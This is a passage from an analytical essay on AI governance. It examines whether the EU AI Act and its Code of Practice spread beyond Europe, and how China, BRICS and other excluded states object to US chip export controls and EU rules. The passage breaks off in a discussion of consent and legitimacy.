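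Publishing a summary of training data is among the easiest duties in the Act to meet, and it applies even to open models. If Chinese developers skip it, they are unlikely to follow the more demanding rules in countries where no law requires them to. The AI Office has since questioned some of these developers, so their behavior could change.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. None of the large Chinese developers has signed.

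An earlier version of the Commission's list of signatories had 28 names. Eight small organisations have since disappeared from it and one has joined, and the Commission has not explained the changes. The largest signatories have all stayed.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign the Code do not get the legal certainty it gives signatories. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

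Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove its compliance another way.

Signing the EU code of practice is a fairly easy way for AI developers to reduce their regulatory risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatures show that American companies want to stay in the European market, but not that they would follow the same rules in Brazil.

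### Whether the Code changed safety practice worldwide

The Code applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and does not require the company to treat other countries the same way. In practice, a developer that trains one model for the whole world has little reason to test it twice. It also has little reason to protect the weights differently in each country, because a thief would get the same model wherever the theft happened.

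This would make people elsewhere safer only if the Code led companies to do something they would not have done otherwise. Much of the Code describes what the leading companies were already doing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks predate it.

Manipulation is a better test because the Code made companies assess it when they disagreed about it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Three months later, the Code listed harmful manipulation as one of four compulsory risks, so OpenAI still has to assess it for its most capable models on the European market. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a tier for harmful manipulation to its framework, which is not limited to Europe. The timing fits a Brussels effect, though DeepMind had already been researching manipulation and may have added the tier anyway.

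Other parts of the Code, such as incident reports to the AI Office, are easy to confine to Europe. A company could also release a model in the United States first and finish its European paperwork later.

### What companies say about the Act

The broadest evidence of de facto spread comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on how 2,973 companies govern their use of AI. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% are headquartered outside the EU. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports this as a sign that the EU is starting to set a global standard.

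The percentage hides how few companies are involved:

- 13% of the 2,973 companies have a formal AI governance framework: about 386
- 53% of those refer to the AI Act: about 205
- 47% of those have their headquarters outside the EU: about 96

These 96 companies are about 3% of the sample, and about 34 of them are American. The Foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based". It is concentrated in information technology companies, which make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group. One in five American IT companies in the sample cites the Act.

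Hajdari also goes too far in saying that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. A company in Chicago that sells hiring software in Germany can come under the Act, so it may be citing a law it already has to follow. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this legal reach from foreign lawmakers' imitation of the EU. In the Brussels effect that Siegmann and Anderljung describe, a company does more than the law requires, for instance by giving its customers in Chicago the same protections as its customers in Berlin. The Foundation's figures cannot show how many companies do this.

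Companies can adopt written AI policies before they know how to carry them out. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide require a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it.

### Products that companies withheld from Europe

Bradford's theory also requires that a company cannot cheaply make a separate product for Europe. Apple has shown twice that it can.

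On June 8, 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that can read what is on a user's screen and act across apps. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) reports that Apple would keep it off iPhones and iPads in the EU but offer it there on Macs. By the time the assistant launched in September, Apple had also excluded its watches in the EU. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that Apple did offer the assistant in the UK. In early November, the German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* found no change for European iPhones and no release date.

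Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that requires the largest platforms to let competitors' services work with their devices. Apple says regulators want it to give any company's assistant almost unlimited access to a phone, which hackers could exploit to steal passwords or photos. Apple (2026) proposed an intermediary system to limit this access and wanted to launch Siri AI while introducing the system over 18 months. It says the Commission rejected all its proposals.

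The Commission's account differs from Apple's. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The two accounts are compatible if Apple wanted to launch first and open its phones to competitors later. Apple's security concern may be genuine, but the company also has a commercial interest in limiting competing assistants' access to its phones.

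Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple also cited the same law in 2024, when it withheld its first set of AI features from European iPhones. It released them there in the spring of 2025.

When Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it denied the licence to people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. The downloaded files could not block users in the EU, so the restriction relied on companies' fear of a lawsuit.

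Meta's policy has since changed in a way that has little to do with geography. In October 2026, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open and kept its more capable Muse Wonder closed. At least one Dutch company, Nebius, offers the open model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the AI Act rewards this split, because open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave safety and capabilities as the reasons for keeping the best models closed, and avoiding some paperwork seems a weak motive.

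Apple's two delays are good evidence that a company can switch off an AI feature by country, and even by device. Neither delay resulted from the AI Act, so they are poor evidence that its safety rules drive products out of Europe. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that the Act may well spread, but acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services.

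The EU AI Act's rules will probably spread unevenly. Testing and security requirements apply to the model itself, so their benefits tend to reach every country where a company sells it. Labels on AI-generated images, notices that a user is talking to a chatbot, and rights to complain apply to the product built around the model. A company can offer these in Portugal and leave them out in Angola at little cost.

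### Laws that resemble the AI Act

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act as a whole. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, identified Canada and Brazil as the large economies moving closest to the European model. Canada's bill then collapsed, and Britain decided against a comprehensive AI law, according to *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* (Loring and Ramsden, 2026). Chile has proposed a law that Privacy Laws & Business considers a real imitation of the Act.

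Brazil, South Korea and California each share something with the EU, but their texts differ in what they borrow.

| Place | Stage | Point of comparison | The EU's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Bans uses of "excessive risk" and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" ones | Bans uses of "unacceptable risk" and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" ones |
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Safety duties start at 10^26 training operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |
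| California | Law in force since January 2026 | Defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No figure for the harm that counts as a systemic risk |

Brazil's senators borrowed the structure of the EU's AI Act, including its division of AI uses by level of risk. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this kind of copying, because a government can save a lot of work by starting from a detailed foreign text.

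South Korea's AI Basic Act has some European features, such as a requirement that large foreign providers appoint a local representative. It also uses a computing threshold to trigger extra safety duties, but the threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face extra duties in the EU but not the equivalent ones in South Korea.

Siegmann and Anderljung were right that California would regulate AI, but its Senate Bill 53 is weak evidence that the EU's rules spread there, even though it resembles them. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those several of them already had. It also gives a figure for how severe a harm has to be, which the EU's Code leaves to companies.

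Proving that one law inspired another is hard because governments facing the same problem can arrive at similar answers. Copied wording or an unusual shared detail is better evidence of influence than a shared concern about dangerous models.

### American pressure and the 2026 delays

The US government has tried to stop European rules from spreading to American companies. Bertuzzi reported that when the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, the Trump administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. Later that month, President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory, along with limits on their access to American chips. He did not single out the AI Act, but the threat linked Europe's supply of computing power to how it regulates its own market.

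American industry makes a related argument about cost. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects that fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover, even if AI is a small part of its business. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and AI revenue of about $13 billion a year. The maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which for Microsoft is about $8.5 billion, or nearly two thirds of a year's AI revenue, so the worry is reasonable. The 7% maximum she quotes, nearly $20 billion, applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

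Nagrath is also right that Chinese companies escape most of these costs because they sell so little in Europe, but they also earn little there. The Act gives Chinese developers an advantage elsewhere only if compliance in Europe raises American companies' costs or prices in places like Indonesia. For high-risk systems, the Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would add at most 6–10% to investment in development, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

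Some European companies also wanted a pause. Kaplan cited a petition called "Stop the Clock", backed by 40 large businesses, including Airbus and Mistral. The Commission proposed amendments in late 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a further year, until August 2028. But it also tightened the Act by banning AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026.

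These delays affect the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread. A company in Singapore that prepared its hiring software for August 2026 paid for compliance before it had to, while its competitors saved money by waiting. Such companies may expect another delay the next time the EU sets a deadline. Governments that look to the EU for a model also cannot yet see whether the high-risk rules work. South Korea's duties for what it calls high-impact AI took effect nearly two years before the EU's equivalent duties will, though its government suspended fines for at least the first year.

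The EU can still set a standard for the most capable models, because the Omnibus kept August 2026 as the start date for enforcing the EU's rules on them. Companies also care more about what the Commission enforces than about what it once proposed. If the Commission orders OpenAI to add a safeguard, OpenAI may well apply it to the whole model, as Anthropic did with the filter it built after the American order in June. If the Commission avoids such orders for fear of tariffs, the Code will probably do little to change companies' plans anywhere.

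European officials are no longer relying on the Brussels effect alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after President Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Brussels was pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Siegmann and Anderljung counted such negotiations among the ways other countries come to adopt European rules. Other governments can refuse or ask for changes in those talks, unlike when a company makes a decision about its products.

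### Companies whose governments have no vote

Many of the companies that must follow the Act come from countries with no say in it. Britain left the EU more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act, but a British company with EU customers may still have to comply, as Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* explains. Turkish companies are in the same position, according to Mondaq. Turkey has been in a customs union with the EU for three decades but has no vote on EU laws.

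These companies can comment on drafts, lobby officials and ask the AI Office for advice. The law firm King & Spalding describes a growing set of European institutions that outsiders "Must Navigate from the Outside". Microsoft has a large office in Brussels for this purpose. A software company of 20 people in Ankara probably has nobody assigned to read the Commission's guidelines. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung advised foreign governments and companies to take a larger part in the EU's process, which was sensible but much easier for rich ones.

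Critics call the spread of such rules regulatory imperialism. They argue that when a company builds one product to European requirements, customers in other countries face higher prices or missing features because of rules written by politicians they could not vote for. Those customers might have chosen differently. A health ministry short of doctors, for example, could reasonably accept a less thoroughly documented diagnostic tool if it came sooner and cost less.

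The usual reply is that companies choose which markets to enter. Every government sets conditions on what companies sell in its territory, and the EU does not stop anyone from selling a different product in Kenya. Companies decide for themselves whether to save money by using one version everywhere. Kenya also remains free to write its own AI law.

This reply works well for Apple, which withheld Siri AI in Europe but kept selling iPhones there. It is weaker for a Turkish company that sells recruitment software mostly to German employers, since leaving the European market could mean closing down. It also answers a company's complaint better than the complaints of its customers outside Europe, who never chose to enter any market and receive whatever version the company finds cheapest. These customers may benefit, for instance from better security, but the company still makes the decision.

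The reply also does not fully cover companies that fall under the Act only because people in Europe use their system's output, like the recruitment firm in Bangalore with a German client. The EU can fairly say that the firm knew its client was German and that the ranking affects people applying for jobs in Germany. But if the firm did not know where its rankings would be used, it is hard to say that it chose to enter the European market.

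## What China, BRICS and other excluded states object to

A company that dislikes a foreign AI rule can comply with it, leave the market or lobby for a change. Its government can also object in public. China does this more often than any other government, and usually claims to speak for developing countries as well as its own companies. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), makes some of the same points in milder language.

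On November 17, 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule on rented chips, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He said Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far, interfering in China's trade with other countries and suppressing its high-tech industries.

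Guo's statement combines several complaints. He disputes Washington's authority over trade between other countries, says the rule holds back Chinese development, and suggests that its security purpose is a pretext. Other Chinese statements also call the controls discriminatory. A government could be right about one of these complaints and wrong about the rest, and a change that resolves one may not resolve the others.

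| Complaint | A change that would answer it | What could still remain |
|---|---|---|
| The affected governments had no part in the decision | Negotiations or a vote before the rule | A strict limit, if most governments wanted one |
| The rule treats countries or companies unequally | One limit for everyone, Americans included | A limit that Washington chose alone |
| The rule holds back development | More chips, or money and training to make up for them | A preference for American suppliers |
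| The rule serves commerce or power, not safety | Conditions that follow from a published estimate of the danger | Slower development in countries that officials consider dangerous |

### No part in the decision

In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted which countries had joined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the G20's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly developing countries, had joined none.

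The advisory body counted participation in discussions, which doesn't measure influence over chips. Germany took part in all seven initiatives but had no vote on any American licence requirement. China, Russia, India, Brazil and South Africa endorsed the G20 principles, so they are not among the 118 countries that took part in none. The governments that complain most loudly about exclusion therefore have more of a voice in these discussions than a country like Chad.

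China set out its main demands in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). It calls for more "representation and voice" for developing countries and the same rules for all, and supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. International Business Times noted that China announced the Initiative a day after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023.

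The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, met in Havana a month earlier and rejected technological monopolies that hinder poorer countries' development. In a July 2025 statement on AI, BRICS leaders said global governance should be representative and respect sovereignty. ITWeb Africa reports that they wanted to base it in the UN system to make it inclusive and legitimate. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said at the September 2026 BRICS summit that developing countries were in the front row for crises but "in the back row when it comes to decision-making", according to Business Today's *BRICS flags unilateral tariffs, non tariff measures* (2026).

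These governments want a larger say in making global rules, but no global rule yet limits chips or frontier models. Even if they got it, a data centre in Jakarta would still need permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to order H100s. A larger say would affect the American controls only if Washington agreed to let a global body review or replace them.

The complaint also applies less well to the AI Act than to the chip controls. In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says companies supplying AI to other countries should "strictly abide by their laws". By that principle, a Chinese developer selling a model in Lisbon should follow the AI Act, although China had no vote on it. BRICS leaders similarly say AI governance must operate under national regulatory frameworks.

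BRICS governments object more strongly to European conditions that affect their other exports. In their New Delhi Declaration of September 2026, they criticised protectionism under the "guise of environmental objectives". The Indian Express' *BRICS unanimously condemns unilateral tariffs, pushes for WTO reform* (2026) discusses this criticism alongside the EU's carbon tariffs. If the AI Act began to cost Indian or Brazilian exporters as much as those tariffs do, their governments might call it protectionist too.

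### Unequal treatment

When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Guo accused it of introducing hierarchies into AI to maintain American hegemony, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. The rule did rank countries, in three groups. In the 2023 Initiative, China had said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* reports that China's Commerce Ministry still called American chip measures "discriminatory" in June 2026.

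The November 2026 rule also discriminates between companies in the same country. In Malaysia, for example, an American-owned data centre can avoid the licence requirement that applies to its Malaysian neighbour. Chen Hong, an academic at East China Normal University, called this exemption ironic in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. His objection has merit regardless of his politics, because a Malaysian operator with no interest in China could make the same complaint.

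Still, any control based on danger has to treat some buyers differently. Few governments would want a weapons laboratory to have the same access as a children's hospital. In 2023 China called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and for managing AI systems according to their risk. The dispute is therefore about whether American categories match the danger closely enough.

The country groups in the export controls match military and AI capability only roughly, since Haiti, which has no comparable military or AI industry, is in the same arms-embargoed group as Iran and Russia. China's complaint has been weaker since January 2026, because Washington has approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers on terms it does not offer the rest of the group.

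### Blocked development

In their 2025 statement, BRICS leaders said that all countries, whatever their stage of development, must have the right "to benefit from, develop, and use" AI (TechAfrica News, *A Seat at the Table*, 2025). At the same summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). In New Delhi, the leaders condemned unilateral sanctions for "deepening the digital divide", among other harms. They meant sanctions in general, so this is only indirect evidence of their view of chip licences.

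The strongest recent evidence comes from Southeast Asia. International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data centre investment since 2021, and that Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. On the day after BIS announced the November rule, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20%. Investors evidently expected these companies to lose business. But a fall in construction shares is a poor measure of the harm to Malaysia's own use of AI, because data centres that served Chinese customers could bring in a lot of money without giving Malaysian schools or hospitals better AI.

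American licences are not the main obstacle to AI development in most of Africa. A Kenyan company can generally buy an H100 without one, if it can pay for the chip and the electricity to run it. African governments' plans reflect this. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy concentrates on data, infrastructure, skills and regulation suited to African conditions. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a $60 billion fund for AI, and ending all American controls would do little to raise that money.

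China seems to object more to Washington's power to cut off its chip supply than to the number of chips it gets. By November 23, 2026, Beijing had turned away most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Guo was asked that day whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that President Trump was willing to sell. He replied that China had already made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Chen told Global Times that the United States "can raise costs but not cap China's growth", which would mean that the controls slow China's development but do not block it.

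The complaint is probably most serious for countries between these two cases, such as Indonesia and Brazil. They have the money and the demand for large data centres but no domestic chipmaker to supply them. Both now need licences and cannot tell how many chips BIS will approve next year.

### Commerce or power in place of safety

The Chinese government often says that the United States uses national security as a pretext. Much of the best evidence for this comes from the American government, which tied the Diffusion Rule to technological leadership and defended the H200 sales partly by saying they would help American technology companies.

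Chen attributes the November rule to pressure from Congress and a power struggle between departments in Washington, an explanation that does not quite fit the charge of hegemony. The rule's unusual origin at the Treasury and the National Security Council makes this plausible. Officials hurrying to silence domestic critics can design a rule badly without planning to dominate other countries.

There is also evidence against the commercial explanation. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls and lobbied against them for years, and the American cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers abroad face the same limit as their competitors. The rule's supporters in Congress talk about China's military much more than about company profits. Guo himself pointed out in January 2025 that American technology companies and industry associations opposed the Diffusion Rule, which is hard to reconcile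 with the idea that Washington wrote it to benefit them.

A fairer test of an export condition is whether it would make sense if American companies gained nothing from it. The ban on military users passes, but the rule that American buyers get H200s first fails. Many of the controls combine both kinds of condition, so a government can object to the commercial parts without rejecting the security case for the rest.

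### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest in building an alternative. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai. Arab 48 reports that its founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Asian members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The United States did not join.

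Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation, and since November they have been subject to American licence requirements because of their alleged diversion risk. BIS did not mention WAICO when it explained its choice of countries, but the overlap gives both governments another reason to wonder what they are being judged on.

At the conference after the signing, Xi Jinping said WAICO answered a call from the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, said "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Xi also opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας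 στην AI* (2026).

China's offers so far mostly concern development. Xi announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A separate Chinese government plan covers access to computing power, better data and open-source software (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

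WAICO's stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI. Xinhua's accounts mention no capability threshold, inspections or penalties. Members therefore get a seat but, as far as is public, no common risk level to vote on. China also has a commercial interest in WAICO. At the same Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links many of its chips to train large models. A country that took up Chinese training, open models and Huawei hardware would also get Chinese developers' choices about what a model should refuse to do, much as a buyer of the American "full-stack" packages gets those of American developers.

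### The UN bodies

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and supports two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all UN members, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

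In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel released its first thematic brief on September 21, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The Dialogue comes closer than WAICO to resolving the complaint about participation, because Chad can take part on the same terms as China. But neither UN body can set binding limits, and the General Assembly restricted both to non-military uses of AI. American officials justify the chip controls largely by citing the danger of military and intelligence use, so the UN bodies can examine only part of the case for the controls.

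China's 2025 plan also suggests building platforms where countries could recognise one another's safety assessments, a more concrete idea than most of the plan. If Brazil and the EU accepted each other's tests, a Brazilian developer might not have to repeat them for Europe. Brazil and the EU would first have to agree on what counts as a good test, and probably on how much danger is acceptable.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

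The proposal closest to a global risk threshold came from two European countries. On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to experts and trusted testing. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

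At its launch, the call to keep AI under human control was signed by 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of several excluded states, among them Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the UAE. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia did not sign, nor did France, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on a report by Politico. The call remains open to other leaders.

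Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check declared nuclear material under agreements with each state. An AI agency would have a harder job, because a model's weights fit on a few hard drives and states have no agreed way to measure a dangerous capability. The call leaves the thresholds to be set later, so its signatories have accepted the idea of a limit without having to agree on what it should be.

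Stubb told Politico that he preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body merely because it belonged to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the next G20, under British presidency, would take up the subject because they are more focused. Those groups would probably move faster, but Singapore and the UAE, which signed the call, belong to neither. Moving the talks there could bring in Washington but exclude some of the governments that asked for a say.

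On November 9, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Shared warnings would help even governments that have no influence over the rules, because a country that learns of a flaw in a widely used model can at least protect its own systems.

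### Washington's reply

In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US vote against the scientific panel's members five months later was consistent with that position.

US officials present the chip controls as an ordinary security measure. BIS says the November rule lets American technology spread for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive computing power from uses that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The Commerce Department says it is aligning its rules on remote access with those on physical shipments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

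The argument for this position is strong. States have long refused to sell militarily useful goods to their rivals, normally without consulting them first. An international body that included China and worked by consensus would never approve a control directed at China, so requiring the body's agreement would amount to dropping the control. The argument is less convincing as a reason not to consult Brazil or Thailand, because the US government needs their governments' help to find the Chinese customers it says it worries about there.

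The United States negotiates mostly with one government at a time. Besides its deals with the Gulf states, it agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the first meeting was expected around Xi and Trump's November meeting in Shenzhen. Such talks might reduce the danger of an AI accident between the two countries, but they would also leave two governments to settle questions that affect everyone else. China has said it opposes such arrangements when other countries make them.

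### Disagreements among the objectors

The objecting states are divided. BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in May 2026 because Iran and the UAE disagreed, and Indian diplomats had to bridge several disputes before the September summit. The AI passages that Rediff's *BRICS Summit Pushes For Safe And Inclusive AI Development* (2026) quotes from the resulting compromise call for safer systems and wider access to AI resources, but do not name the United States or its chip controls.

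Individual members have reasons to be careful. The UAE signed both the New Delhi Declaration and the Finnish-Norwegian call, and it benefits from a special American list of approved chip buyers. India presents itself as a voice for the Global South, while Trump has been seeking closer AI cooperation with it through the Quad, which also includes Japan and Australia. Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July and signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, which may be sensible for a government that does not know which institution will matter.

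They also disagree about how much authority a global body should have. BRICS leaders said in 2025 that each country must keep the right to shape its AI policy in line with its own goals and laws, according to ITWeb Africa. An institution that could verify safety, as Stubb and Støre propose, would need access to data centres and perhaps to models. China or Russia might object to inspections on their territory as much as to American licences. A state can want both sovereignty and common safety rules, but it has to give up some sovereignty if others are to verify that the rules are followed.

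### China's rare-earth controls

Most awkwardly for Beijing, China uses export controls itself. On October 9, 2025, its Commerce Ministry announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, which gives it at least as tight a hold on rare earths as Washington has on chip design.

From December 1, 2025, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to send certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, to another country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A $100,000 batch of magnets from a German factory would have needed a licence if it contained $100 worth of Chinese rare earths. The ministry also claimed control over some rare-earth products that foreign companies made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology. The American foreign direct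 product rule, which Chinese officials call long-arm jurisdiction, works the same way.

Under the rules, the ministry also planned to decide case by case whether companies that make advanced chips or develop AI with potential military uses could get rare earths. Strict enforcement could have delayed chip production in Taiwan and South Korea, and therefore AI development in countries that had no dispute with China.

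The ministry defended the rules much as BIS defends its own. It pointed to military uses and said that it was requiring licences rather than banning exports and had informed some governments in advance. It also argued that China's control list had about 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 on the American one. Chinese officials presented the rules partly as a response to BIS, which ten days earlier had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Retaliation explains the timing of the rules, but not why they should require foreign companies, such as a German magnet maker, to get permission from Beijing.

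This record undermines China's credibility when it argues that no state should control trade between others. It has little bearing on the complaints of Kenya or Brazil, which have not imposed comparable controls on anyone. China suspended the October rules in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Washington, but kept the licence requirements it had introduced that April for several rare earths. As of November 2026, the truce was due to expire in January 2027.

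## Whether an imposed AI standard needs the consent of those it affects

When governments complain that they had no part in writing these rules, they rely on an old principle of international law that a state has to follow only the rules it accepts. By this argument, a state does not have to follow an AI standard it never accepted.

1. A rule that binds a state is legitimate only if that state has accepted it.
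2. The American chip controls and the EU's AI Act bind states that had no part in writing them.
3. Those states have not accepted the rules.
4. The rules are therefore illegitimate for those states.

The argument that AI rules need the consent of the countries they bind works only if "bind" keeps the same meaning throughout. Legally, neither export controls nor market access rules bind Malaysia or Brazil, because both place their duties on companies. In practice, the rules do limit what people in those countries can buy and build, but requiring consent for that kind of effect goes far beyond international law. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, for example, borrowers in Brazil pay more, but hardly anyone thinks Brazil's congress should have to approve the decision.

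Even the legal principle of consent has exceptions. States that became independent in the 1960s had to follow existing customary law, although they had never had a chance to object to it.

A more plausible version would require consent only when a state tries to rule people abroad. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) defines ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to disobedience or benefits to obedience. The Federal Reserve does not rule Brazilian borrowers in this sense. BIS comes much closer when it limits how much computing power a company in Johor may rent out from chips it already owns, and threatens to blacklist the company if it disobeys. The EU rules a Chinese developer that sells in Lisbon, but not a Kenyan hospital that buys a model with European safeguards.

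### Refusing to sell, and go-it-alone power

Defenders can reply that the rules bind nobody. A seller may refuse to sell, a country that dislikes American terms can do without American chips, and a developer that dislikes the AI Act can stay out of Europe.

But the seller is Nvidia, not BIS, and Nvidia would gladly sell to a Thai data centre without a licence. Governments often restrict their own companies' sales, and few people object in principle. That defence is weaker when both companies are foreign, as when a Malaysian firm resells its chips to a Thai one. Neither has refused to trade, so a seller's freedom to refuse cannot explain why Washington may stop them.

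The reply also assumes that a buyer who accepts the terms has consented to them. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber gave the best-known reason for doubting this in *Ruling the World* (2000), which describes "go-it-alone power". Some states can set up a new arrangement by themselves, and doing so ends the old one for everybody. Other states then join because staying out has become worse than it used to be, though they may still prefer the old arrangement to either joining or staying out.

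Suppose a Thai data centre company scores its options out of 10.

| Option | Value to the company | Available before the rule? | Available after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chips without a licence | 10 | Yes | No |
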